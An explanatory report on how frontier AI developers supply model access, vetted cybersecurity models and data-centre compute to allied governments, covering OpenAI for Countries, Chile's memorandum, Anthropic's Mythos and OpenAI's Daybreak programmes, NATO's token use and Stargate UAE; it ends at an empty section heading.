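# How AI companies' model access and compute support for allied governments shape deployment

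## The parties and the kinds of agreement

A few companies, most of them American, build the most capable general-purpose AI models (frontier models). Governments elsewhere that want such models for schools, permit offices, hospitals or armed forces usually have to get them from one of these companies. The companies provide permission and technical means to use a model (model access), help obtaining the chips and data centres that run it (compute support), and testing, security advice and staff training (safety assistance). Since 2025, some of them have combined these in agreements with individual countries. The best-known package is OpenAI for Countries, run by the maker of ChatGPT. How much such an agreement changes what a government can do depends on who holds each part of the technology and whether the agreement is binding.

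### Training, weights and inference

A developer trains a model by using software to repeatedly adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts its training text well. Further rounds of training then shape how it behaves. Training a frontier model occupies a very large number of specialised chips for weeks or months. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. A single answer takes little computing, but a public service with millions of users needs many chips every day, so computing capacity matters even to a government that will never train its own model.

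A model's weights are a set of files. Anyone with a copy and enough suitable chips can run the model without its developer, and the developer cannot take the copy back. Some developers publish weights, as the French company Mistral has done for several models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models private. Customers use those models over the internet, either through an app such as ChatGPT or through an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send text to the model and receive the answer. A ministry that uses a model this way has no copy of the weights, so it can use the model only while the supplier keeps the service running, and the text of each request goes to the supplier's servers.

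A government can also have inference done on its own soil. In November 2026 Abu Dhabi and OpenAI began converting selected regulations into a form that software can read, so that a model can help officials check permit applications. According to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi Crown Prince meets OpenAI's Sam Altman* (2026), the computing is done on chips in data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a first pilot on food imports is running. Local inference can keep requests within the country's borders, but it does not by itself give the government the weights, because a developer can run its model on machines in the country and remain the only party able to open the files.

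### Four parties and what each controls

| Party | What it controls | How it can stop or change supply |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The weights, new versions, the usage policy (its rules on what customers may do) | Suspend an account, retire a model, alter rules or safeguards |
| Cloud or data-centre operator | The machines, their location, physical access, the customer's capacity | Refuse capacity or end hosting |
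| Home government (the one with legal authority over the developer) | Export rules, sanctions, orders to its own companies, export finance | Forbid, delay or attach conditions to a sale |
| Recipient | Its budget, its choice of supplier, the data it lets in, the tasks | Decline, limit the use, switch supplier |

One company can fill two of these roles, as Google and Microsoft do by building models and running clouds. Microsoft also had an exclusive arrangement to distribute OpenAI's models until April 2026. OpenAI has since sold them through Amazon's cloud as well and announced sales through Google's, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads globally and sells GPT-6 Astra models* reports. A ministry that bought GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, from Google Cloud would pay through Google's marketplace and use Google's access controls and data-governance tools, but OpenAI would keep the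 weights and set the usage policy. Either company could end the service. Buying through a second cloud would give the ministry another operator, but the developer and the developer's home government would be the same.

The home government promotes AI exports as well as restricting them. The US Commerce Department runs an American AI Exports Program, which helps American AI firms win deals abroad, and OpenAI is one of its anchor partners. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups*, reports that Washington has also pushed federal financing for AI exports. Mistral's home government is France, so a recipient that buys from Mistral deals with Paris rather than Washington.

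The recipient is sometimes less clear than the table suggests. The partners in OpenAI's Greek programme are the government, the Onassis Foundation and Endeavor Greece, according to OpenAI (2025). In Australia, Commonwealth Bank and the retail groups Coles and Wesfarmers play a large part in the training courses that OpenAI describes. An agreement named after a country may therefore place few or no duties on the state itself.

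### OpenAI for Countries

OpenAI (2025) launched OpenAI for Countries on 7 May 2025 as a branch of Stargate, the American data-centre project it had announced that January with Oracle and SoftBank. The offer was mainly about infrastructure. OpenAI would help a country build data centres on its territory, provide a version of ChatGPT adapted to its language and public services, keep developing security and safety controls, and raise a national start-up fund from local capital and its own. Partner countries would invest in expanding Stargate worldwide, and so in what OpenAI called "continued US-led AI leadership". OpenAI promised to coordinate all of this with the US government and aimed for ten projects with countries or regions in the first phase.

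The first partnership, a data-centre project called Stargate UAE, followed that design. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* presents it as a joint undertaking with the Emirati company G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Later partnerships often did not follow it. Greece's agreement of September 2025 concerns secondary schools and start-ups, and Ireland's begins with training for small firms, which OpenAI is to provide together with the enterprise ministry. In January 2026 George Osborne, a former British finance minister who had become the programme's head the month before, announced new strands in education, health, skills, disaster response, cybersecurity and start-up support. Osborne (2026) argued in *How countries can end the capability overhang* that most people use these systems for far less than the systems can do. He cited OpenAI's own usage data, in which a typical power user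 draws on about seven times as much of the models' advanced reasoning as a typical user, and some countries use three times as much per person as others. OpenAI sells the products whose use these figures measure, and a gap in usage does not establish a gap in public benefit.

As OpenAI's offer has changed, so has what partners give in return. At the 2025 launch, the company asked them to invest in Stargate. A government that accepts subscriptions or training courses gives the company users, contacts in its ministries and perhaps later sales instead.

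Eleven countries had signed up with OpenAI by 21 January 2026, each with a differently structured deal, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI seeks to increase global AI use in everyday life* in The Straits Times. Estonia was putting ChatGPT Edu into its secondary schools, and in Norway and the UAE OpenAI was working with other companies on data centres where it would be the first customer. OpenAI's goal of ten projects referred to infrastructure collaborations, and some of the eleven deals include no data centre, so the number of sign-ups does not show that OpenAI had reached its goal.

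The present number of countries is uncertain. A November 2026 article in the Chilean newspaper El Mercurio, reproduced in GDA's *Así es el acuerdo entre OpenAI y el MinCiencia que firmó Lincolao* (2026), counted ten besides Chile. That would make eleven again, although Malta had joined in May, when OpenAI (2026) agreed to bring ChatGPT Plus, its paid subscription, to all citizens. Together, Reuters, El Mercurio and the official announcements name thirteen: Australia, Britain, Chile, Estonia, Germany, Greece, Ireland, Italy, Malta, Norway, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. Thirteen is therefore a reasonable minimum for November 2026, provided that no country has left. The related Education for Countries scheme adds Jordan, Kazakhstan, Slovakia, and Trinidad and Tobago, which would make seventeen. That scheme's Italian member is CRUI, the conference of university rectors, not the Italian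 state.

The word "allied" applies only loosely to the governments on the list. Britain, Germany, Italy, Norway, Estonia and Greece belong to NATO, and South Korea and Australia have their own defence treaties with the United States. But Ireland and Malta are neutral, and Kazakhstan belongs to the Collective Security Treaty Organization, the military alliance that Russia leads. No legal category covers all of them, so an allied or partner government here means one that a developer is willing to supply and that its home government is content for it to supply. This is a political judgement, which the developer or its home government can revise without amending any treaty.

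OpenAI describes the programme's intended partners in ideological terms, as countries that "would prefer to build on democratic AI rails" over authoritarian alternatives. Yet the first to join, the UAE, is a federation of hereditary monarchies. The criterion OpenAI uses in practice may be closer to a goal listed in its paper on security for the programme, which is to "build a broad international coalition to promote U.S.-built democratic AI". On that reading, whether the technology is American matters more than how the recipient is governed.

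### Announcements, memoranda, contracts and licences

Press releases use "partnership" for almost any of these arrangements, and the word conceals large differences in what the parties owe each other.

An announcement is a public statement of intent and binds nobody. In October 2025 OpenAI's *Argentina's AI opportunity* (2025) described a collaboration with the company Sur Energy that "hopes to bring first Stargate project to Latin America", after talks with President Milei and members of his cabinet. Thirteen months later Chile's science minister could still call her country the first in Latin America to set up a direct collaboration with OpenAI. Even a project under way can stop. OpenAI paused its British project in April 2026, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI's head of countries says Canada has the energy and land*. El Mercurio still listed Britain as a member seven months later.

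A memorandum of understanding is a signed text in which two sides record what they intend to do together. Courts normally can't enforce it, though the parties can include binding clauses. Memoranda differ a good deal in substance. Singapore's represents a commitment of more than S$300 million by OpenAI, centred on an applied AI laboratory, according to the country's Ministry of Digital Development and Information. Outsiders can later check that sum against actual spending. The joint statement that the British government signed with Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and publicised with its AI Adoption Summit of June 2026, is looser, committing them to close collaboration. The accompanying package of more than £200 million is government money, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders*.

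A procurement contract fixes the product, price and duration of a purchase, and usually also how the supplier must handle data and what happens if one side fails to perform. The clearest published terms come from a domestic deal, OpenAI's multi-year agreement of September 2026 with the US General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency. Eligible public bodies get half off their usage and pay no licence fee, which is normally $15 per user per month, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*. Abu Dhabi's arrangements of November 2026 are closer to procurement than most foreign ones. They include a five-year agreement between OpenAI and Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, and a deployment at the state oil company ADNOC.

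A licence is permission to use something on conditions, and two parties can issue one. The developer licenses its software, or published weights, under terms that may exclude some uses. The home government may separately require an export licence before advanced chips or other controlled technology leave the country. A ministry can therefore have a valid contract with the developer and still be unable to take delivery.

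### OpenAI for Chile

Chile's agreement with OpenAI is a thin memorandum. Science minister Ximena Lincolao and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed it in California, and OpenAI announced it on 17 November 2026. Cooperativa's *Datos estatales* (2026) reports that the document is three pages long and that, according to the minister, Chile's foreign ministry reviewed and authorised it. It covers the use of AI in the science ministry's administration, training for civil servants and help for start-ups. El Mercurio obtained the text and found that it mentions ChatGPT Work, ChatGPT Edu, the coding tool Codex, advanced models, and cybersecurity and health products as possibilities to explore.

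The memorandum includes no investment, no minimum purchase and no infrastructure in Chile, and these omissions matter more for deployment than what it does include. According to OpenAI's announcement, the two sides will agree activities, eligibility, resources and access to technology separately. The signature therefore gave no Chilean agency a right to any model. The government told the press that the text is non-binding, awards nothing and grants no exclusivity, according to an EFE news agency report in Infobae, *Gobierno de Kast firma acuerdo con OpenAI y genera dudas* (2026).

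According to El Mostrador's *Ministra Lincolao acuerda con OpenAI capacitar funcionarios* (2026), the first phase is free for the state and open to any interested public body, and bodies that go on to specific projects will pay for them. The government has not said how much they will pay or for which projects.

The part of the agreement most likely to have an effect is a joint committee of ministry and company representatives, which is to meet monthly at first. According to Cooperativa's *Lincolao firmó acuerdo con CEO de OpenAI para incorporar IA* (2026), the committee will choose the priority agencies and use cases and judge success by time saved, service quality and user satisfaction. It can recommend projects but cannot approve contracts or commit resources.

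Gael Yeomans, an opposition deputy who formally requested the text, objects to this arrangement because a supplier would help identify the state's needs before any tender exists. Claudia López, a researcher at Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence, fears that preferential treatment could give one supplier a great deal of citizens' data, and that institutions could lose abilities by relying on one company. However, the memorandum leaves every agency free to buy elsewhere, and the same minister had signed with another AI company, ElevenLabs, a week earlier. Yeomans's objection seems sound, because whoever helps write the list of problems has some influence over which products look like solutions. But the extent of that influence depends on whether agencies then hold open tenders with specifications a competitor could meet, and none has been held yet.

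Data is the other point of dispute. Lincolao defended the agreement by saying that the parties to a memorandum explore and talk, while any handover of data takes place in a purchase or a tender, according to La Nación's *Ministra Lincolao defiende acuerdo con OpenAI y descarta intercambio de datos*. The government says the training will use open and synthetic data, with no personal information or confidential state databases. This appears correct as a description of the memorandum, but "future contracts" will set the terms for data processing and information security, according to the text that El Mercurio saw. Chile has postponed its new personal data protection law until December 2027, so an agency that buys before then will have to write into its own contract any safeguards it expected from that law.

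## What model access gives a government

Chile's memorandum with OpenAI names several products but gives no agency a right to use any of them. When a later contract supplies a model, how much the agency can do without asking anyone depends on how the model is supplied. A supplier that runs the model on its own servers can withdraw both permission and access within minutes. An agency that holds a copy of the weights is still technically able to run the model after its licence expires.

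The table below lists seven forms of model access on a scale from an ordinary subscription to possession of the weights. In the third column, "refusal" means that a model declines a request because its developer trained it to do so or placed a filter in front of it.

| Form of access | Who can read the requests | Who sets refusals | Who decides on updates and retirement | Who can stop the service |
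|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Enterprise accounts | Developer, within contract limits; the recipient's administrators | Developer; the recipient can add restrictions | Developer | Developer |
| Programming interface (API) | Developer or cloud operator, within contract limits | Developer; the recipient can add restrictions | Developer; the recipient can often stay on one version until its retirement | Developer or cloud operator |
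| Vetted access to a restricted model | Developer, usually with extra monitoring | Developer, which relaxes them for approved users | Developer | Developer, also by withdrawing approval |
| Instance in the recipient's country | Local operator; the developer if the contract allows it | Developer | Developer and operator | Developer, operator or local authorities |
| Instance without outside connections | Recipient and the staff who run the machines | Developer, at delivery | Developer offers new versions; the recipient installs them | Whoever controls the machines; the supplier only by withholding licences, updates or repairs |
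| Weights | Recipient | Recipient, within the licence | Recipient | Recipient |

In the first five rows the home government can also stop the service, by giving an order to the developer or the operator.

The recipient's control rises unevenly from row to row. Vetted access provides a stronger or less restricted model than the ordinary API, but the developer usually monitors its use more closely. Hosting and possession change where a model runs and who controls it, but that model may be older or weaker. A government can therefore hold the weights of one model, use a second through an API and wait for approval to use a third.

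### Subscriptions, enterprise accounts and the API

A public product is one the developer sells to anyone. Malta's scheme to bring ChatGPT Plus to its citizens is an example, with the state arranging the subscriptions while OpenAI runs the product and processes the conversations. An enterprise account comes with a contract covering the whole organisation. Administrators decide who has access and which functions staff may use, and the developer normally promises not to train its models on what they type. The ChatGPT Edu accounts in Estonian schools are of this kind. Neither gives the customer much say over the model, which can change from one school term to the next.

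Through an API, an agency builds its own software around the model. It can add instructions, connect its own documents and block topics. It can often write its programs for one fixed version, but that version won't be available indefinitely. According to TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026), a directory entry on one of OpenAI's security models, the older GPT-5.5-Cyber Preview will retire on 1 February 2027. OpenAI introduced the successor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, in August 2026, so an agency with a procedure built on the older model has less than six months to test and move it.

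Developers also change what a model will do from one version to the next. On 17 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to its flagship GPT-6 Astra, with a lower price and stricter cyber safeguards. OpenAI expects the safeguards to constrain some vulnerability research and security testing, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reports. Customers cannot undo such a change by fine-tuning the model (training it further on their own material), because OpenAI does not offer fine-tuning for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026).

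The choice of cloud gives an agency some influence over where the computing happens. ModelIndex.ai's *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists eight providers that sell the same model. Amazon and Microsoft charge 10 per cent more to process requests only in the United States than to process them anywhere. Even an API customer can therefore pay for a location, but the payment determines only where its requests go.

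### Vetted access to restricted models

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began withholding certain models, or certain abilities of their models, from ordinary customers because of cybersecurity concerns. A model that finds an unknown flaw in widely used software helps both the engineer who wants to repair it and the intruder who wants to exploit it, and both may send the same request. The companies therefore started to judge the user as well as the request.

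Anthropic was the first to do this on a large scale. In early April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and restricted it to participants in Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft, but no governments. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

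The programme is by invitation (Fortune, 2026), and Anthropic chose participants mainly by how much damage an attack on their software would do. When it announced about 150 additional organisations on 2 June, Anthropic wrote that a successful attack on any of their codebases could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each new organisation also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic decided on the expansion after several weeks of work with existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government.

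This criterion favours companies that write software over agencies that protect a country. A national cybersecurity agency maintains little of the code that its country's hospitals and power stations run on, and it can benefit when a vendor in the programme repairs that code, even if the agency has no access itself. Anthropic similarly described many of the new partners as vendors whose code other organisations, including governments, rely on. By June, according to the company, the original partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Finding flaws improves security only once they are repaired, and Anthropic described verification, disclosure and patching as the bottleneck.

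The second cohort came from more than 15 countries. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* repeats a Financial Times list, from an unnamed source, that includes Britain, Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea and India. An organisation's inclusion does not mean that its government had the model. According to 9to5Mac (2026), the FT also named NATO as a new participant, which would be a more direct case of a public body having access.

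Anthropic has since turned the invitation into something closer to an application. Its Cyber Verification Program lets security teams apply for abilities that the company blocks for others, and vetted organisations can use its newest restricted model, Claude Mythos 5.2, through this and a parallel programme for life scientists. Anthropic explains in *Claude Mythos 5.2* that Mythos 5.2 and the publicly sold Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. They differ in the safeguards that block or limit Fable's work in risky areas. Vetted access in this case is therefore only a matter of permission, since the approved agency and the ordinary customer use the same weights and Anthropic decides which of them gets a full answer.

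Approved users also give up some confidentiality, because Anthropic keeps Mythos customers' requests and answers for 30 days by default to check them for misuse. A security agency's requests may describe unrepaired weaknesses in its own networks. Anthropic is preparing an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which runs automatic checks on records stored in the customer's own systems. Until it is ready, some customers in the verification programme may keep existing agreements that Anthropic stores nothing.

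### How Daybreak sorts its users

OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak, which sorts users by the work they want to do. The company's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue supports common defensive work with OpenAI's mainline models, and Daybreak Red gives approved organisations specialised cyber models for more sensitive tasks. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces, including defence and law-enforcement bodies.

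OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* advises most teams to start with Blue for work on their own systems. Organisations need separate approval for Red. TrustList reports that every Red organisation may use GPT-5.6 Cyber but needs further approval for GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November 2026, and must protect its accounts with single sign-on and multi-factor authentication. When deciding whether to approve an applicant, OpenAI considers the applicant's identity and trustworthiness, the risk, the intended use and how far the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Governments have a separate application route. The criteria do not entitle allied states to approval, and OpenAI alone applies them.

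The tiers performed very differently in OpenAI's own test of demanding requests, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. The mainline GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 1.5 per cent of them and the specialised GPT-5.6 Cyber in 95 per cent, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services*. Sol's low score may reflect refusals as much as lack of ability, so the test does not measure how much more capable Cyber is. The distinction hardly matters to an agency, because the task goes undone either way.

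Even within a tier, OpenAI chooses the model. Its developer page, *Daybreak Blue*, describes Blue as an alias, a name that points to whichever model the company has assigned to it. The default is GPT-5.6 Sol. An agency that writes its software for the alias automatically gets improvements but also new refusals, which may arrive in the middle of an incident.

Some users object that the vetting favours attackers. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report in which security researchers complain that the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can take a model with published weights and remove its safeguards. The complaint is persuasive for routine defence, where delay is harmful and attackers need no one's approval. It is weaker for the specialised models if they are clearly better than any model with published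 weights, because releasing them freely would help attackers too.

A government may also benefit from a restricted model without having access to it. Under a partner programme that OpenAI expanded in August 2026, firms such as Accenture, Capgemini and Palo Alto Networks use the Daybreak models on their customers' behalf. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) specifies that access stays with the approved partner. A ministry that hires one of these firms receives findings and repairs but cannot query the model itself, and it may lose the service if it changes contractor.

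### Britain, the EU and Mythos

Allied governments had unequal access to Mythos within days of its announcement. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that examines frontier models, tested Mythos Preview and published its assessment in April 2026. The EU had almost no access. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that Politico interviewed officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, and only Germany's, the BSI, confirmed talks with Anthropic. In these talks the BSI learned how the model worked, but it could not test the model itself. ENISA, the EU's own cybersecurity agency, would not say whether it was in contact with the company.

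Commentators offered two explanations. The Decoder argued that Europe had no institution with the same technical standing as the British institute. The institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested at least 16 models, while the European Commission's AI Office employed over 125 people but had struggled to hire and to fill leadership posts. Laura Caroli, a researcher who had helped draft the EU's AI Act, argued instead that the law's binding duties did not yet apply because Anthropic had not released Mythos on the European market. The Decoder noted, however, that under the EU's guidelines even a developer's internal use of a model can count as a release if a service sold in the EU depends on it.

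Later events suggest that staffing was not the only obstacle. Anthropic invited ENISA to join Glasswing in the following weeks, although neither the agency nor the AI Office can have changed much in that time. Before ENISA could use its place, a US export directive of June 2026 required Anthropic to suspend access for foreign nationals. ENISA learned that it would get no access, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. The American firms Cisco and Dragos kept the preview. By then the decisive obstacle was the US directive, which more hiring in Brussels would not have removed.

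While the EU was failing to get access to Mythos, OpenAI offered the Commission GPT-5.5-Cyber, its own restricted model at the time. The Commission could have used either company's model to search its own software for flaws, but it needed Mythos to judge what an attacker could do with it. An offer of access that satisfies defenders may therefore be useless to regulators.

ENISA got access to the newer Claude Mythos 5 in September 2026, three months after the model's release to selected partners (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later*, 2026) and five months after talks began (BDM, *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The agency was testing the model, according to an AFP report in The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026), and BDM reports that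 it was also testing GPT-6 Astra. By mid-November, OpenAI was working with ENISA and the national cybersecurity agencies of France, Germany and Poland, according to Zorz (2026), *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens*.

The EU now has vetted access to models from both companies through one agency, ENISA, but it is much less clear how far that access helps defend EU institutions. On 22 October the Commission detected an attack on its own systems that it later attributed to the misuse of a publicly available AI tool. It took several applications offline. Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026) reports that the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, declined for security reasons to say whether it had used AI tools to defend itself. CERT-EU, which had been warning EU institutions about such attacks,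 is separate from ENISA, and giving the agency that tests models access to them does not by itself give access to the people who respond to intrusions. Anthropic has also released Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 since ENISA's approval, and it is unclear whether that approval covers them.

### NATO's 300 billion tokens

NATO is the only allied body whose volume of use a supplier has published. OpenAI writes in *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* (17 November 2026) that it provides advanced cybersecurity models to NATO's core institutions through the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which runs the alliance's shared networks. NATO has used "up to 300 billion raw input and output tokens per month" in this work.

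A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, and it averages roughly three-quarters of a word in English. Developers charge several times as much for output tokens, which the model produces, as for input tokens, which the customer sends. Three hundred billion tokens a month is about 225 billion words, or about 116,000 tokens every second. No staff could type or read that much, but the volume makes sense if programs feed the model source code and security logs around the clock and resend the same material at each step of a long task.

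The cost depends on the price list, the share of tokens that are output, and the share of input that is cached. Cached input is input the model has recently processed, which developers store and charge much less for. Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol* gives the prices of OpenAI's two newest general models. Per million tokens, GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 for input, $0.40 for cached input and $40 for output, while GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2, $0.10 and $10. TrustList lists GPT-6 Cyber at $20, $2 and $100.

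OpenAI has not published its mix of input and output tokens. Programs that examine code read far more than they write, so this estimate assumes a plausible ratio of one output token for every nine of input, or 30 billion output and 270 billion input tokens a month. On GPT-6.2 Astra without caching, the input costs $2.16 million at $8 per million tokens and the output costs $1.2 million at $40 per million, for a total of $3.36 million a month. The last column of the table assumes that four-fifths of the input is cached.

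| Model | Monthly cost without caching | Monthly cost with 80 per cent of input cached |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $0.84 million | $0.43 million |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $3.36 million | $1.72 million |
| GPT-6 Cyber | $8.4 million | $4.5 million |

The estimate is sensitive to the share of tokens that are output. If a third were output, Astra without caching would cost $5.6 million. OpenAI halves the price for work that can wait, but it charges more for very long requests and for storing input in the cache. The word "raw" in OpenAI's statement probably means that cached tokens count in full, which would favour the right-hand column. "Up to" means that 300 billion is the figure for the busiest month. NATO's past bills followed older price lists and perhaps included a negotiated discount. At today's prices, a month at this volume would probably cost between about $0.5 million and $8 million.

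The number measures how much text passed through the models, not how many weaknesses NATO found or repaired, and it comes from the seller. NATO's side of the announcement is a comment by Dylan Browne, the head of NCIA. He gives no volume in the remarks quoted in Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models*. He says the agency will study its token consumption to control costs, compare competing products and make purchasing decisions, so it seems to be still deciding what to buy. If the FT's report about Glasswing is right, NATO had a second supplier to compare with from June.

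### A model on the government's own soil

NATO and ENISA each need continuing permission from a company abroad to use its model. Many governments hope to avoid this dependence by bringing the model into their own countries, and the last three rows of the table describe different ways to do so.

A model can run in a data centre inside the country, as in the Abu Dhabi permit project, without anyone there being able to read its weights. Recent data-centre chips support keeping the weights encrypted on disk and decrypting them only in protected memory, after a remote server has checked the machine and released a key. A developer that operates that server can withhold the key the next time the machine restarts.

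An air-gapped instance of a model has no outside network connections, including to the supplier. Google sells its Gemini models in this form to customers with classified data. Technicians bring in updates on physical media, and the supplier can't monitor requests or switch anything off remotely. The product is still sealed, so the customer can't copy the model to other machines. The customer may also have to renew its licence periodically and rely on the supplier's engineers for repairs.

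A government that has the weights in readable form can run the model without the developer. It can also train the model further and remove its refusals, though the licence may forbid some of this.

Suppose a ministry runs an American model in a state-owned data centre in its own capital, and its data never leave the country. One useful test of whether the ministry has the model is how long it could keep using it if the developer stopped cooperating tomorrow. If the machines need a key from the developer, it could continue until the next restart at most. If the instance is air-gapped with an annual licence, it might have some months. If the ministry holds readable weights, it can continue for as long as it has working chips and staff. It has the model only in this last case. In the others it has a locally hosted service, which improves confidentiality but little else.

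A five-year contract probably secures a ministry's supply against a developer that loses interest, but it is weak protection against the developer's home government. An American supplier must obey American export law whatever it has promised, and its contracts usually include that condition. The June directive concerned foreign nationals, so keeping the server on the ministry's own premises would not have exempted its users. Such an order cannot recover readable weights from a foreign data centre, but it can forbid the developer to send the next version or to help with the current one.

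One drawback of holding a model's weights is that the copy stays as it was on the day of delivery. In Anthropic's own tests of its restricted models, Mythos 5.1 scored 78.3 per cent at rediscovering known software flaws, and Mythos 5.2, a single update later, scored 89.6 per cent. A cyber agency that had somehow secured the weights of Mythos 5.1 would be sure of keeping it, but would soon be defending its networks with the weaker model. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers foreign governments the weights of its restricted cyber models, so a ministry that insists on holding the weights has to choose among models whose developers are willing to provide them.

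## Compute support and who controls the data centre

A ministry that holds a model's weights still needs chips to run it, and a ministry without the weights depends on its supplier having enough chips for all customers. Companies usually announce compute support as a number of megawatts in a particular country. That number measures how much electricity a site can draw, not who may use the machines. A government can therefore have a very large data centre on its territory and still buy computing like any other customer.

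### Five layers of control

Different parties can hold different parts of the same data centre.

| Layer | What the holder decides | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|
| Land and power | Whether the site goes ahead and how much electricity it gets | Host government and utilities |
| Building | Who rents the halls | Property developer or investor, sometimes state-owned |
| Chips | Who gets the machines, and whether to move or sell them | Cloud company or investor |
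| Operation | Who may log in, what software runs, whose account to close | Cloud company |
| Right to use the capacity | What the chips compute and for whom | Whoever signed the capacity contract, often a model developer |

Stargate Norway, which OpenAI announced in July 2025, shows how little control a host state may have over a data centre on its territory. The Norwegian industrial group Aker and the British data-centre company Nscale were to own the site near Narvik in equal shares. It would have 230 megawatts of capacity and 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026, with OpenAI as the first customer. Under this plan, the Norwegian state grants permits and regulates the grid, but it does not own the chips, operate the site or have a contract for capacity. A Norwegian ministry that wanted to use the site would have to buy access from Nscale or OpenAI.

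A host government can still tax a data centre, regulate it, cut its electricity or seize it. These powers make it easier to stop a data centre than to use one. A state that seized the site would have the chips, but it could not run the developer's model if the weights were encrypted and the developer held the key. It could run a model with published weights instead, until the machines needed parts or software that only the manufacturer supplies.

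### Stargate UAE

The UAE-US AI Campus and its first phase, Stargate UAE, are sometimes confused. The campus is a plan for up to 5 gigawatts of data centres near Abu Dhabi, while Stargate UAE is a 1-gigawatt cluster, of which 200 megawatts were to open in 2026 (The National, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, 2026). In January 2026 the UAE's AI minister put the cost above $30 billion. *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026) applies that figure to all 5 gigawatts, but Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* applies it to the first gigawatt. The Reuters version is much more plausible, because spreading $30 billion over 5 gigawatts gives $6 billion per gigawatt, which would hardly pay for the buildings and electrical equipment, let alone the chips.

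The Emirati state has firmer control over the project's lower layers, the buildings and power supply, than most host governments do. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, which leads the project. G42's subsidiary Khazna Data Centres is the developer. State-backed utilities are adding the power, including a 1-gigawatt gas plant built for data centres and a solar and battery project that should deliver another gigawatt around the clock from 2027. The country needs both because, according to The National, the project's first gigawatt of data centre capacity alone would at full load use almost three times as much electricity as all the UAE's data centres do now.

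According to the partners' joint announcement in May 2025, G42 would build the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. It is less clear who will own the chips.

The UAE's right to use the capacity is even vaguer. OpenAI has said that the site could serve users within 2,000 miles, an area with up to half the world's population. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that it will be able to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. Neither statement specifies how many chips the UAE can use, at what price, or with what priority when demand exceeds capacity. The closest thing to an allocation was a preliminary agreement between the US and UAE governments, described in press reports in May 2025. It would have let the UAE import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies operating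 there.

OpenAI's security conditions narrow the host's role further. In its paper on security for the country programme, OpenAI promises to continuously oversee everyone with access to its models and systems, and to grant that access only with its direct approval. It also assesses the risk of each new model before deploying it, because some advanced models may be "incompatible with certain deployment environments". A site that qualifies for one model could therefore fail to qualify for its successor, and the host would have paid for a data centre that can run only the older model. The condition is reasonable enough, since stolen weights cannot be recovered, but OpenAI alone judges whether a site is suitable, and the paper gives no criteria for that judgement.

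Under the framework the two governments announced in May 2025, the UAE also committed to investing in, building or financing American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own. Reuters reports that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology, which removes the most obvious alternative supplier. Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, presents this as a deliberate choice. "We are not hedging," he said in May 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026).

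### What was running by late 2026

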